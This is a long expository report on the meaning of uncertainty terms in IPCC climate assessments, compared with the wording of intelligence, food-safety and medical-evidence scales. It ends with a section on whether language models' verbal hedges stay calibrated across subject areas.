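If the analysis is sound, both readings lead to the same sentence. If authors learn that it ignored a source of error, such as a change of instruments partway through the record, the two readings lead to different statements, even with the same evidence and the same doubt. An author who holds the interchangeable reading is less sure about the ice and lowers "very likely" to "likely". One who holds the two-step reading keeps "very likely", because the analysis still gives 90 percent, and adds "medium confidence".

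WGI has sometimes lowered a probability to account for doubts and sometimes kept the probability and rated its confidence separately. In the Third Assessment, it calculated a probability of more than 90 percent that human activity had significantly affected the climate, then lowered it to "more than 66 percent" because of doubts about the models, according to *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008). The report did not mention this change, which became known only when a researcher studied how the authors had worked. In 2013, WGI again lowered a "very likely" to "likely", this time openly, in its estimate of the warming from greenhouse gases. Yet in the same report it called it "very unlikely" that climate sensitivity exceeds 6°C and expressed its doubt through a separate rating of "medium confidence".

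Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, suggests a sensible rule for choosing between the two. Under this rule, authors lower the likelihood term when they are fairly sure that the missing uncertainty would weaken the finding. If they can't tell which way it would change the result, they keep the term and lower the confidence level. The Note doesn't require this, and Dethier doesn't expect every past finding to fit the pattern.

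The readings also affect how to interpret a likelihood term with no stated confidence level. Under the Note, such a term implies "high" or "very high" confidence, which could mean confidence in either the analysis or the claim. Suppose a model that everyone trusts gives a 55 percent chance that a region will get wetter, and the authors write "more likely than not". They have high confidence in the model but very little in the claim that the region will get wetter, so the unstated confidence must refer to the analysis. With "extremely likely", the ambiguity is easy to miss because the authors usually trust both the analysis and the claim.

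### Two kinds of probability

Even if every author adopted the two-step reading, their analyses would still produce different kinds of probability. In classical statistics, a probability describes how often a method would succeed or fail over many uses. A 90 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and updates it with the data. A 90 percent credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 90 percent probability, given that prior and those data.

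A method's long-run success rate can differ from how confident someone should be in a particular interval it produces. For example, a classical method might return a 90 percent interval of 0.2 to 1.1°C for a quantity that physics already shows can't be below 1°C. The method's long-run success rate is still 90 percent, but nobody who knows the physics should be 90 percent sure that this interval contains the true value. A Bayesian analyst would have built that knowledge into the prior.

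According to Dethier, WGI's 2013 report used "likely" for both classical and Bayesian results. The finding that greenhouse gases had caused 0.5 to 1.3°C of warming between 1951 and 2010 came from classical confidence intervals in two studies, while the estimates of climate sensitivity came from Bayesian studies. WGI's AR6 report combined both kinds of result in a single estimate of how much warming humans had caused since 1850–1900. The table shows each study's 5 to 95 percent range for two of the periods covered.

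| Source of the estimate | 1986–2005 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian study | 0.52–0.77°C | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Classical study | 0.32–0.94°C | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Third study | 0.58–0.82°C | 0.94–1.22°C |
| WGI's "likely" range | 0.3–1.0°C | 0.8–1.3°C |

The IPCC took the narrowest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covered all three studies. For 1986–2005 the classical study alone determined both ends. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to whatever method the IPCC authors judged best. The "likely" attached to this range is not a long-run success rate or anybody's degree of belief. Such scores let the IPCC compare studies without first settling an old dispute about statistics, but a planner can't safely multiply one by the cost of a flood to get an expected loss.

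This account convincingly explains what "likely" means in WGI's reports, but it explains little of the difference between fields. The mixture occurs mainly in WGI, whose authors use likelihood terms the most. The Bayesian and classical ranges for 2010–2019 differ by little more than a tenth of a degree at either end, which is too small a difference to explain why economists avoid the scale.

It matters more for consistent accuracy. WGI's "likely" range covers the whole 90 percent interval of every study in the table. Unless the studies share some serious error, findings made this way should be right well over two-thirds of the time. A "likely" finding from a chapter without that margin would be wrong more often, even though both groups used the word as defined.

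Harris (2021) is more critical in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on the IPCC's framework. Some likelihoods come from the spread of results across a collection of climate models, which Harris argues is not a coherent probability in either the classical or the Bayesian sense. If so, when IPCC authors lower the likelihood term afterwards, as they often do, they are correcting a number that had no clear meaning.

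### What authors said about their own practice

For the study of the special reports, Janzwood interviewed 14 people, who were either authors from the land and ocean reports (two chapters each) or IPCC officials who trained and supported authors. Only two had ever worked on a WGI report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the scientists who use likelihood terms most. Most of the 14 described the two-step reading. One described the interchangeable reading almost exactly, saying that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust in a finding.

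An author from the ocean report described another way to handle a doubtful model. The team had numerical projections for glaciers, but the models that ran for 100 years were fairly simple. The team therefore dropped the likelihood term and wrote "medium confidence", rather than lowering the likelihood term or adding a confidence level to it. The author admitted that the team had not done this consistently and had not been sure whether it should.

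The interviewees also disagreed about how confidence relates to evidence and agreement. Most thought each cell of the grid had one correct confidence level, so that "medium evidence, medium agreement" meant "medium confidence", as did "limited evidence, high agreement". The Note allows different levels for the same cell, so these interviewees had apparently treated a rough guide as a fixed rule.

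Even authors who used the formula differed in when they applied it. Some converted evidence and agreement ratings to confidence levels in every clear case and kept the ratings only for awkward combinations, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". Others kept the ratings throughout the chapter and converted them only for the executive summary and the SPM.

Two interviewees rejected the formula. They saw rating the evidence as commenting on the literature, and stating a confidence level as "owning" the judgement and accepting some blame if it proved wrong. Janzwood points out that this distinction is hard to maintain, because rating the evidence also requires someone to decide how much is enough and which studies are good. Even so, an author who holds this view may hesitate to write "high confidence" where a colleague would readily convert the ratings. It is unclear how much this matters,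 because in the survey by Kause and colleagues, authors from different fields mostly converted the ratings they were given in similar ways.

Other problems were practical. One author naturally tended to sum up the balance of evidence as "likely" or "unlikely", and had to keep replacing these words with phrases such as "it is expected that". This follows the rules, but it replaces words that have official definitions with phrases that have none. Authors also struggled to decide which sentences needed an official term. One asked where "established fact" ended and "very high confidence" began. In one chapter, the coordinating lead author encouraged the team to end every section with a sentence that included an official term.

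Some teams wrote their sections without the Note's terms and added them once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. This is a poor way to assess evidence, because a team that starts with a finished sentence will be tempted to look for a rating that suits it. Under the Note, teams should weigh the evidence first and word the finding accordingly.

Interviewees blamed time pressure more than anything else. Most authors do IPCC work on top of their regular jobs, often in the evenings and at weekends, and the special reports had shorter schedules than the main ones. Oversight was also limited, since the co-chairs were overloaded and the review editors dealt mainly with comments. One interviewee wanted someone from outside the chapter to "police" the terms in the last round of edits. Several said training had improved but asked for practice examples from their own chapters.

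Lack of time surely explains some of the slips, such as evidence ratings that appear without an agreement rating. But haste alone should produce scattered errors in every field. It would not lead physical scientists to favour likelihood terms and social scientists to avoid them, a pattern that has persisted for decades in reports with longer schedules.

The interviewees also explained why so few uncertain findings reach policymakers. All of them thought an SPM should mostly present the most robust knowledge. Space is limited, and governments may ask why they should approve a statement in which the authors themselves have low confidence. An author who wanted to include such a statement had to defend it vigorously.

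The interviewees said that particular uncertainty terms were rarely discussed at length in approval sessions. WGI's 2021 session seems to have been different. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "unequivocally" and argued against "dominant" because it was not an official term. Germany's delegates, by contrast, asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not simply a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The IPCC authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a time.

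*Uncertainty* suggests that authors use more confidence terms partly because they expect such challenges. That is plausible, although the examples come from a single session. This pressure affects which findings an SPM contains and how many have labels. Neither the interviews nor the record of the 2021 session shows authors raising a rating to get a finding approved.

### Findings about human choice

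WGIII's authors had a more basic objection to the scales. Swart and colleagues, three of whom worked on WGIII's 2007 report, distinguish causal systems from intentional ones. In a causal system, the past determines the future, and a glacier melts at the same rate whatever anyone predicts. In an intentional system, people act on their goals and expectations, so a government that reads a forecast of high emissions may change its policy and make the forecast wrong.

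More research doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of uncertainty. Car engines in the United States steadily became more efficient, and an engineer could have predicted that quite well. But drivers did not use less fuel, because manufacturers put the gains into larger, more powerful and more luxurious vehicles. A forecast of fuel savings would have needed a probability for how people would choose to use the better engines.

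Other disagreements concern definitions. The 2007 WGIII report calculated the costs of cutting emissions with a social discount rate of about 5 percent a year, while private investors typically use 15 percent or more. At 5 percent, a saving of $100 in twenty years is worth about $38 today, and at 15 percent it is worth about $6. Two economists could accept every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether it pays. A policymaker could not learn from a likelihood term that the whole disagreement was about the discount rate.

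The sharpest argument was over emissions scenarios, which describe possible future paths for the economy and its emissions. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who co-wrote the first guidance, wanted to assign them probabilities, because policymakers who receive six scenarios without probabilities will have to guess how likely each one is. Swart and colleagues replied that the scenarios were never forecasts and were all unrealistic, because they deliberately left out efforts to reduce emissions. Probabilities, they argued, would have given the scenarios undeserved authority. Both sides have a point, because policymakers need some idea of which futures are plausible, but their decisions also help determine which future occurs.

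The IPCC's record partly supports this explanation. WGIII refused to use the confidence scale while its levels stood for probabilities, and adopted it after the 2010 Note removed the numbers. WGIII's chapter on how it framed its assessment (IPCC, 2007) states that there is no linear scale from "perfect knowledge" to "total uncertainty". WGIII reserved more precise terms for findings with high agreement and much evidence, such as converging results from several controlled field experiments.

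But the division between natural and social science is less neat than this may suggest. Swart and colleagues note that financial markets supply plenty of data for ordinary statistics, while some climate records are sparse and nobody can experiment on the whole climate. Ha-Duong (2012) argues that vagueness, incomplete knowledge and similar problems affect every science, including the natural sciences. Human choice is a good reason for WGIII to use fewer likelihood terms, but it does not justify weaker support for a "high confidence" finding in WGIII than for one in WGI.

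### Proposed repairs

Mach and colleagues (2017) proposed abolishing the confidence scale. Report authors would instead describe the state of scientific understanding with one of five terms: limited, emergent, medium, divergent or robust. Where possible, they would also judge a likelihood from all the evidence and every plausible source of uncertainty. For important findings, they could publish the likelihood alone. The five terms would supplement the likelihood, or replace it when nobody could judge a probability.

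This would save authors from converting evidence and agreement into confidence, since a single term would cover all three. But Harris objects that it only renames the problem, because if "robust" can stand alone when there is no probability, readers still have to work out what it implies about whether the finding is true, as they do with "high confidence" today.

Publishing only the likelihood has a different drawback, which is that readers can't tell how much research is behind it. The philosophers Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill illustrate this with climate sensitivity. The IPCC gave the same range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, while the research behind it grew enormously.

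Helgeson, Bradley and Hill would keep both scales and define how they relate. They start from a puzzle in WGI's 2013 report, which gave two findings about climate sensitivity:

- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be greater than 6°C (medium confidence).

If the probability of 1.5 to 4.5°C is at least 66 percent, the probability of all values outside that range, including those above 6°C, is at most about a third. That makes values above 6°C "unlikely". This conclusion follows directly from a "high confidence" finding, so it should have high confidence too. Yet the report gives only medium confidence for values above 6°C, which leaves it unclear which confidence level is right.

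IPCC authors can correctly assign different levels of confidence to two statements about the same outcome if confidence applies to the probability range and not to the outcome. They can be very sure that the chance is below a third but only moderately sure that it is below a tenth. In general, they can be more confident in a wide range of probabilities than in a narrow one.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a team has five probability curves for climate sensitivity. The team considers two of them the most plausible, and these give a 1 percent and a 9 percent chance of a value above 6°C. The other three are less plausible but still credible, and give 4, 18 and 30 percent. For medium confidence, the team uses only the two best curves. The chance is then 1 to 9 percent, so the team writes "very unlikely (medium confidence)". For high confidence, the team must use all five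 curves, which widens the range to 1 to 30 percent, so it writes "unlikely (high confidence)". The two statements can't conflict, because the narrower range always lies inside the wider one.

Such pairs of statements could also help with decisions, the subject of an earlier paper by the same three philosophers, *Climate change assessments* (not the InterAcademy Council's review, which has the same main title). A city with a lot to lose could plan for the 30 percent, while one that could cheaply change its plans later might plan for only the 9 percent.

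*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a detailed critique of the proposal, finds no good source for the five curves. Most curves from published studies would use only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or recent temperature records. Such a curve doesn't show what anyone should believe given all the evidence, so ranking these curves by plausibility makes little sense. If each curve had to use all the evidence, authors would rarely have even one. Researchers have produced very few for climate sensitivity, which is unusually well studied, and there may be none for variables such as monsoon rainfall. The critique also finds no principled way to sort the curves into "most plausible" and "credible".

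These objections seem to rule out the proposal as a procedure for every chapter, but its logic is still useful as a check. An editor without any curves could take two published findings about the same quantity, derive what each implies about the other, and ask the authors to explain any conflict. This would help mostly in WGI, because the check doesn't work on findings without likelihood terms.

*An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC* (Aven and Renn, 2015) concludes that the IPCC's treatment lacks a convincing conceptual basis. Aven and Renn object, among other things, that its definition of risk is too narrow and its concepts are too imprecise. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. On this view, confidence in a claim is already a probability, so telling authors not to read it as one makes no sense. In later work,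 Aven adds that authors should report how strong the knowledge behind each probability is.

The IPCC originally defined the probability of an event, in its guidance of 2000, as the degree of belief among lead authors and reviewers that it would occur. Harris proposes returning to that definition. Authors would give a likelihood for every hypothesis, even when the evidence is thin, and would no longer use the confidence scale. The likelihood ranges would also no longer overlap, so a term for about 70 percent would not also cover 99 percent.

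This repair is very attractive because researchers could eventually check whether each field's statements had come true as often as they should. But a number is less useful when the statement it belongs to is vague, as WGII's vaguer findings of 2007 showed.

Dethier raises another difficulty. Climate scientists use many statistical methods, and the IPCC currently reports their results more or less as it finds them. To publish degrees of belief, it would have to decide what everyone should conclude from the studies as well as summarise them. That may be a good idea, but it would change the IPCC's role.

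Janzwood's proposals are the most modest. The IPCC would officially adopt the two-step reading, and authors would name the analysis behind each likelihood term. The land report already named the analysis for land surface warming, giving a "very likely" range of 1.39 to 1.66°C "according to the single longest and most extensive dataset". A likelihood term would always imply high confidence in the analysis. If authors had less confidence, they would use one of the other two scales. They would give a separate confidence level for the finding itself.

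Each chapter team would also agree at the start on how to convert evidence and agreement into confidence, and would print those rules in the chapter. An extra review editor would monitor how the terms were used, and training would use examples from each author's subject.

These changes would be easy to make, but they have drawbacks. One interviewee warned that putting two ratings on one claim would confuse both writers and readers. The rule about high confidence would also have ruled out some useful findings. For example, the upper end of climate sensitivity matters most to anyone worried about extreme warming, but it was rated only medium confidence in WGI's AR6 report. Under a strict version of the rule, the report might have had to omit a probability for it.

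The weakest part of the plan is that each chapter would have its own rules. Each chapter would be consistent with itself, but one team could convert "limited evidence, high agreement" to "medium confidence" while another converted it to "low confidence". Readers could at least look up the difference, which they can't do now, but the teams would have to agree on one set of rules to make the terms consistent across fields.

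### Should every field use one vocabulary?

Swart and colleagues think the Working Groups have good reasons to differ. A single scale can make a measured trend, a model projection and a judgement about politics look like the same kind of knowledge. They would rather IPCC authors explain where the uncertainty comes from, including whether it depends on human choices.

*Uncertainty* adds that a common vocabulary can exclude some knowledge. Every key finding needs an official term, so work that is hard to rate seldom becomes a key finding. This affects close studies of single communities, interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge, some of which may be essential for understanding how people adapt.

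Even so, *Uncertainty* credits the common terms with making it easier to trust and compare findings from different disciplines. Mastrandrea, Mach and Ebi (2011), who helped develop the guidance for the Fifth Assessment, wanted a common framework for the whole report. Policymakers have to compare findings from different fields. A finance ministry, for example, may have to choose between a sea wall, whose value depends on physics, and a subsidy for home insulation, whose value depends on how households behave. If each field used its own words, officials would have to work out how the two sets of findings compared, and they know far less about the evidence than the report's authors do.

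The comparison only helps if the words mean the same thing in each field. If "high confidence" requires more evidence in one field than in another, a shared vocabulary is worse for the ministry than separate ones, because different words would at least have given it a reason to be careful.

One compromise is to keep the common terms but tell readers more about the basis for each rating. Swart and colleagues suggest describing the "pedigree" of key findings, meaning how researchers produced the information. A full analysis would take far too long. A Dutch team found 19 assumptions behind one environmental indicator and 18 behind another. Adding a few words beside each rating would take much less time, and the ministry could then see that one "high confidence" rating was based on tide gauges and the other on surveys of homeowners.

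## Do readers and other fields' official scales agree on the words?

Readers could misinterpret the IPCC's terms even if IPCC authors used them exactly as the Guidance Note defines them. Psychologists asked people what probabilities they took the terms in sentences from IPCC reports to mean. Most answers fell outside the official ranges, usually on the side closer to 50 percent. Organisations in food safety, intelligence and medicine also define words such as "likely" differently from the IPCC.

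### What numbers readers give

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences about the physical climate, based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it.

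One group had no help. Another could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two groups saw percentages beside each term, either the full official range or a narrower one. The table below compares the median best estimates of the first two groups with those of the last two.

| Term | Official range | Median without percentages in the sentence | Median with them |
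|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without percentages, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same number. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. The table of definitions helped only a little. Excluding "more likely than not", about 6 percent of the volunteers' ranges fell entirely within the official ones without the table, and about 14 percent with it.

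Careless answers alone would produce some of the pull towards 50 percent, because an answer for "very likely" can be at most 10 points above the official boundary but up to 90 points below it. Double negatives may have added to the pull. To get enough low-probability sentences, the researchers reworded four sentences, one of which then called it very unlikely that heatwaves would *not* become more frequent. A volunteer who answered 5 percent to the other two "very unlikely" sentences but misread the double negative and answered 90 percent to this one would average 33 percent across the three. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, so the double negatives are probably not the main cause.

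The pattern also held in a much larger 2014 study, which *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised for an IPCC meeting. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed part of the data. Although participants had the IPCC's table in front of them, only 27 percent of best estimates in the British sample and 25 percent in the Australian sample fell within the official ranges.

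These were members of the public, while the SPM is for policymakers. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported two IPCC authors' reactions to the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change the current descriptions, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had seriously objected. But delegates can all accept "likely" without noticing that they have different numbers in mind. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, even IPCC authors gave ranges that fitted the definitions no more than half the time.

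Readers' politics may also affect how they interpret the words. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found that interpretations varied with ideology and with beliefs about climate change, but the Illinois experiment found no consistent link between people's attitudes and their answers.

### "Likely" in Chinese

The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so translators have to find an equivalent for each term. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation*, gave the seven main likelihood terms to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong, China. The students saw the terms without definitions or surrounding sentences.

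The Chinese students' median for "likely" was 50 percent, the same as for "about as likely as not". Their median for "very likely" was 70 percent, which an IPCC author would normally call "likely". British answers were mostly closer to the official ranges, but only two of the 110 British students and none of the Chinese students gave numbers that fitted all seven definitions. When the researchers repeated the study with visitors to parks in London and Jinan, the Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were again 50 and 70 percent.

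The Chinese edition of the 2007 report mistranslated "unlikely" as a word that literally means "impossible", and about half the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. The other differences could come from the translations or from how people in each country talk about chance, and the study can't separate the two.

### Printing the range beside the word

In the Illinois experiment, writing the percentages beside the words every time, as in "very likely (90–100%)", reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53 to 41 percent. When the percentages covered a narrower range, volunteers' own ranges also narrowed and fitted the official ones more often (39 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those who saw the full range).

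The larger study found the same benefit in every language, and the numbers made interpretations more similar between languages. In the 2012 experiment, the benefit did not depend on readers' ideology. This is good evidence for including the numbers, which takes very little effort.

The improvement was modest. In the pooled international results, fewer than half of the estimates for any term were within the official range, with or without the numbers. The Illinois median for "very unlikely" was 17 percent even when the sentence gave a maximum of 10 percent, so some readers evidently saw the number but didn't adopt it.

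The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food and animal feed, tells its assessors to put the number before the word, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because readers then understand it more consistently. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) say in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that the broader question of how to explain uncertainty to non-scientists is under-researched, and they based some of their advice to EFSA on judgement alone.

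Another option is to change the definitions to match what readers already think. Ho and colleagues used American answers to derive new ranges for four terms and tested them on the British and Australian samples. Their better method gave these ranges:

- very likely: 75–100%
- likely: 40–75%
- unlikely: 15–40%
- very unlikely: 0–15%

With these ranges, 50 percent of British and 45 percent of Australian estimates were consistent with the definitions, nearly twice as many as before. But authors could now use "likely" for an outcome with a 40 percent chance, which would probably not happen, partly because the new scale had no term for the middle. Adding one would help, but "very likely" would still cover a 75 percent chance, and WGI would need another term for findings it can support at 90 percent. Printing the numbers avoids this problem because the IPCC can keep its definitions.

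### The event changes the meaning

People also adjust a word's meaning to fit the event it describes. Harris and colleagues cite earlier experiments on the effects of base rate and severity. People assign a higher probability to the same phrase when that kind of event is more common. Someone who hears that snow is "likely" might think of 90 percent for Moscow in January but only 60 percent in May. People also assign a higher probability when the outcome is very bad than when it is fairly neutral.

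Both effects could make readers interpret the same term differently across fields. WGII writes about crop failures and deaths, while many WGI findings concern averages and trends. If severity affects IPCC readers in the same way, they will take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about famine than in one about cloud cover, even if both authors used the official definition.

The Illinois experiment does not show whether this happens, because all 13 sentences were about the physical climate. Volunteers did give "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspected that the vaguer event had encouraged higher numbers, but noted that the events also differed in other ways, such as severity. A proper test would put the same term into sentences from all three Working Groups,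 with events matched for severity, base rate and precision.

Ho and colleagues recommended a separate scale for each application, which conflicts with the IPCC's approach. They reasoned that patients may interpret an "unlikely" side effect differently for an ordinary painkiller than for an experimental drug against a fatal disease. Separate scales make sense for a drug regulator with one kind of reader and one kind of risk, but they would not work well for the IPCC, whose readers have to compare findings from many fields in the same summary.

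### Official scales in other fields

Several organisations have their own scales. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published one in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a psychology paper, lists the scales used by EFSA and the NATO military alliance. The table compares the upper parts of these scales with the IPCC's. It also includes the 2015 scale of Britain's Defence Intelligence and the standard wording of GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence.

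| System | "Likely" | "Very likely" | Strongest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | 90–95% | Almost certain: 99–100% |
| US intelligence | 55–80% | 80–95% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| UK Defence Intelligence | 55–70% | 75–85% | Almost certain: above 90% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely": above 90% | Same as "highly likely" |
| GRADE | Moderate certainty of evidence; no percentage | No standard meaning | No hedge when certainty is high |

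US intelligence analysts call an outcome with a 58 percent chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "more likely than not" or "about as likely as not". The analysts call a 97 percent chance "almost certain", while EFSA calls it only "extremely likely". An "almost certain" statement may have up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong if it comes from a US agency, but at most 1 percent if it comes from EFSA.

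EFSA's scale is the closest to the IPCC's and uses many of the same boundaries, but its ranges don't overlap each other. When EFSA's assessors call something "likely", they are putting its probability at no more than about 90 percent, while the IPCC's "likely" also covers higher probabilities.

The organisations also differ in how they handle doubts about the analysis itself. Under the approach that EFSA's Scientific Committee explains in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), assessors should include as many sources of uncertainty as they can in the probability, adjusting a calculated figure by judgement if necessary. They should describe separately anything they can't quantify, without words that suggest how large or likely it is. An EFSA team that distrusts its model should therefore normally lower the probability, whereas an IPCC team that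 follows the two-step reading would keep the probability and lower its confidence level.

US intelligence analysts report likelihood and confidence separately, as the IPCC does, but ODNI forbids them to put both in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". The IPCC has no such rule, although in a survey by Kause and colleagues the confidence level affected how IPCC authors read "likely".

People in a field don't necessarily use the words as its official scale defines them. When Ho and colleagues asked 27 British intelligence analysts what probabilities the terms conveyed, their answers fitted the American scale better than their own organisation's for most terms. In an undated CIA survey, both analysts and policy officials most often put "almost certainly" at 90 percent, below the US standard's minimum of 95 percent. A former writer and editor of intelligence assessments claims in an opinion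 piece for The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of thousands of assessments used the framework. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that many analysts write "likely" in its ordinary sense.

### When "probably" describes the evidence

In medicine, "probably" often has no probability range. Many authors of systematic reviews use GRADE to rate the certainty of their evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating depends on such things as bias in the trials, conflicting results and small samples. GRADE's standard wording then turns the rating into a plain sentence:

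- High certainty: the drug reduces headaches.
- Moderate certainty: the drug probably (or likely) reduces headaches.
- Low certainty: the drug may reduce headaches.
- Very low certainty: the evidence is very uncertain about whether the drug reduces headaches.

Suppose trials show, with moderate certainty, that 15 of every 100 people who take a drug get headaches, compared with 20 of every 100 who don't take it. A review will then say that the drug "probably" reduces headaches. The word means that the evidence is fairly good, and that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. It doesn't mean that the reviewers calculated a 66 percent chance that the drug works. In IPCC terms, it is closer to "medium confidence" than to "likely", although the two systems rate evidence by different rules. A patient might also conclude that the drug will probably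 work for them, but on these figures it prevents headaches in only about 5 of every 100 people.

Readers of climate reports also infer judgements about evidence from words that officially express only probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents saw either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They gave the two phrases similar average probabilities (24 and 19 percent respectively), but 48 percent thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" at a round-table discussion disagreed with the others, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility".

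A round table may itself suggest a debate, so Juanchich and colleagues ran another experiment with the phrases in newspaper headlines. Participants still thought that fewer scientists would agree with the "unlikely" forecasts. They also rated the evidence for the "unlikely" temperature forecast as weaker, but the difference for rainfall was not statistically significant.

These readers took a likelihood term as a sign of weak evidence and disagreement, which the IPCC rates separately. In a further experiment, readers inferred more scientific agreement from "10–33%" than from "unlikely". Printing numbers alongside the words might therefore reduce this problem too, though the experiment only tested the number as a replacement for the word.

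### Text that mixes these meanings

Language models learn from text that can include climate assessments, medical reviews, intelligence reports and a great deal of writing by people who have never seen an official scale. "Likely" may mean at least a 66 percent chance in a climate report and a 55 to 80 percent chance in a US intelligence report, while in a medical review it may mean that the evidence is moderately good. Often the text doesn't define which meaning applies.

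Models may learn each field's way of expressing confidence along with its facts. A model's "probably" would then reflect the quality of the trials in medicine and something closer to a probability in geopolitics, and users would have no sign that the meaning had changed. To test this, researchers could train otherwise identical models either on text that uses "likely" in one sense or on text that uses it in several, then compare how the models hedge across subjects.

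Official definitions may have little influence on models, since most writers don't use them. The accuracy of a model's hedges could also vary between fields for a simpler reason. A model could have learned a single meaning for "likely" and still be right less often when it uses the word about law than about chemistry, because it has learned less about law and doesn't lower its confidence to match.

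## Do language models' hedges keep their meaning when the subject changes?

Marker confidence is the share of answers containing a given hedge that are correct. Suppose a model uses "likely" in 200 answers about physics and 200 about public policy, and gets 160 of the physics answers and 110 of the policy answers right. Its marker confidence for "likely" is 80 percent in physics and 55 percent in policy. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the long-run rate in policy is probably between 48 and 62 percent.

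Whether this is inconsistent depends on how "likely" is defined. The IPCC defines it as 66 to 100 percent, so the physics answers fit and the policy answers don't. Results of 95 and 70 percent would both have fit, even though the gap between them is just as wide. A difference in accuracy therefore shows inconsistency only when a result falls outside the stated range, or when the scale gives the word a single value. If a developer had told users that "likely" means about 80 percent, for example, neither 70 nor 95 percent would have matched.

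Most hedges from models come with no guarantee of how often the hedged claims are right. Researchers have therefore asked whether someone who learns how often a model's "likely" claims are right in one subject can rely on that figure in another. In the example they can't, because someone who expected 80 percent of the "likely" policy answers to be right would find that 55 percent were.

### Hedges scored by accuracy

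Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models and seven sets of questions with known answers. Three sets covered general knowledge and common sense, three covered school mathematics, medicine and law, and one mixed many academic subjects. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models, all from 2024. The researchers asked each model to answer every question and add one hedge of its own choice, such as "fairly certain".

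For each hedge W, dataset D and model M, the researchers calculated marker confidence from the dataset's training questions:

Conf(W, D, M) = correct answers containing W ÷ all answers containing W

They then treated each hedge's percentage as a forecast for new questions and measured how far off it was. Their measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by forecast, finds the gap between forecast and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

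ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − forecast|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the policy test also had 100 answers with "possibly", of which 45 were right, and "possibly" had been right 50 percent of the time in physics. The forecasts from physics are 25 percentage points too high for the 200 "likely" answers and 5 points too high for the 100 "possibly" answers. The error is (200 × 25 + 100 × 5) ÷ 300, or about 18 points. Forecasts that were too low by the same amounts would give the same error, because the measure ignores direction.

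The table shows the errors Liu and colleagues found, in percentage points. The last column shows how similarly each model's hedges ranked by accuracy across datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Hedges, same dataset | Hedges, different dataset | Numbers instead of hedges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.09 | 15.95 | 22.70 | 0.11 |
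| Mistral 7B | 10.58 | 24.81 | 24.46 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.85 | 23.60 | 21.84 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.66 | 20.38 | 17.98 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.78 | 10.40 | 8.86 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.65 | 17.15 | 12.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 8.55 | 11.84 | 7.56 | 0.28 |
| Average | 8.17 | 17.73 | 16.60 | 0.21 |

On average, the error more than doubled when the forecasts came from a different dataset. The accuracy of individual hedges also varied widely across datasets. For a hedge that was right 70 percent of the time overall, the standard deviation would typically have been about 16 percentage points.

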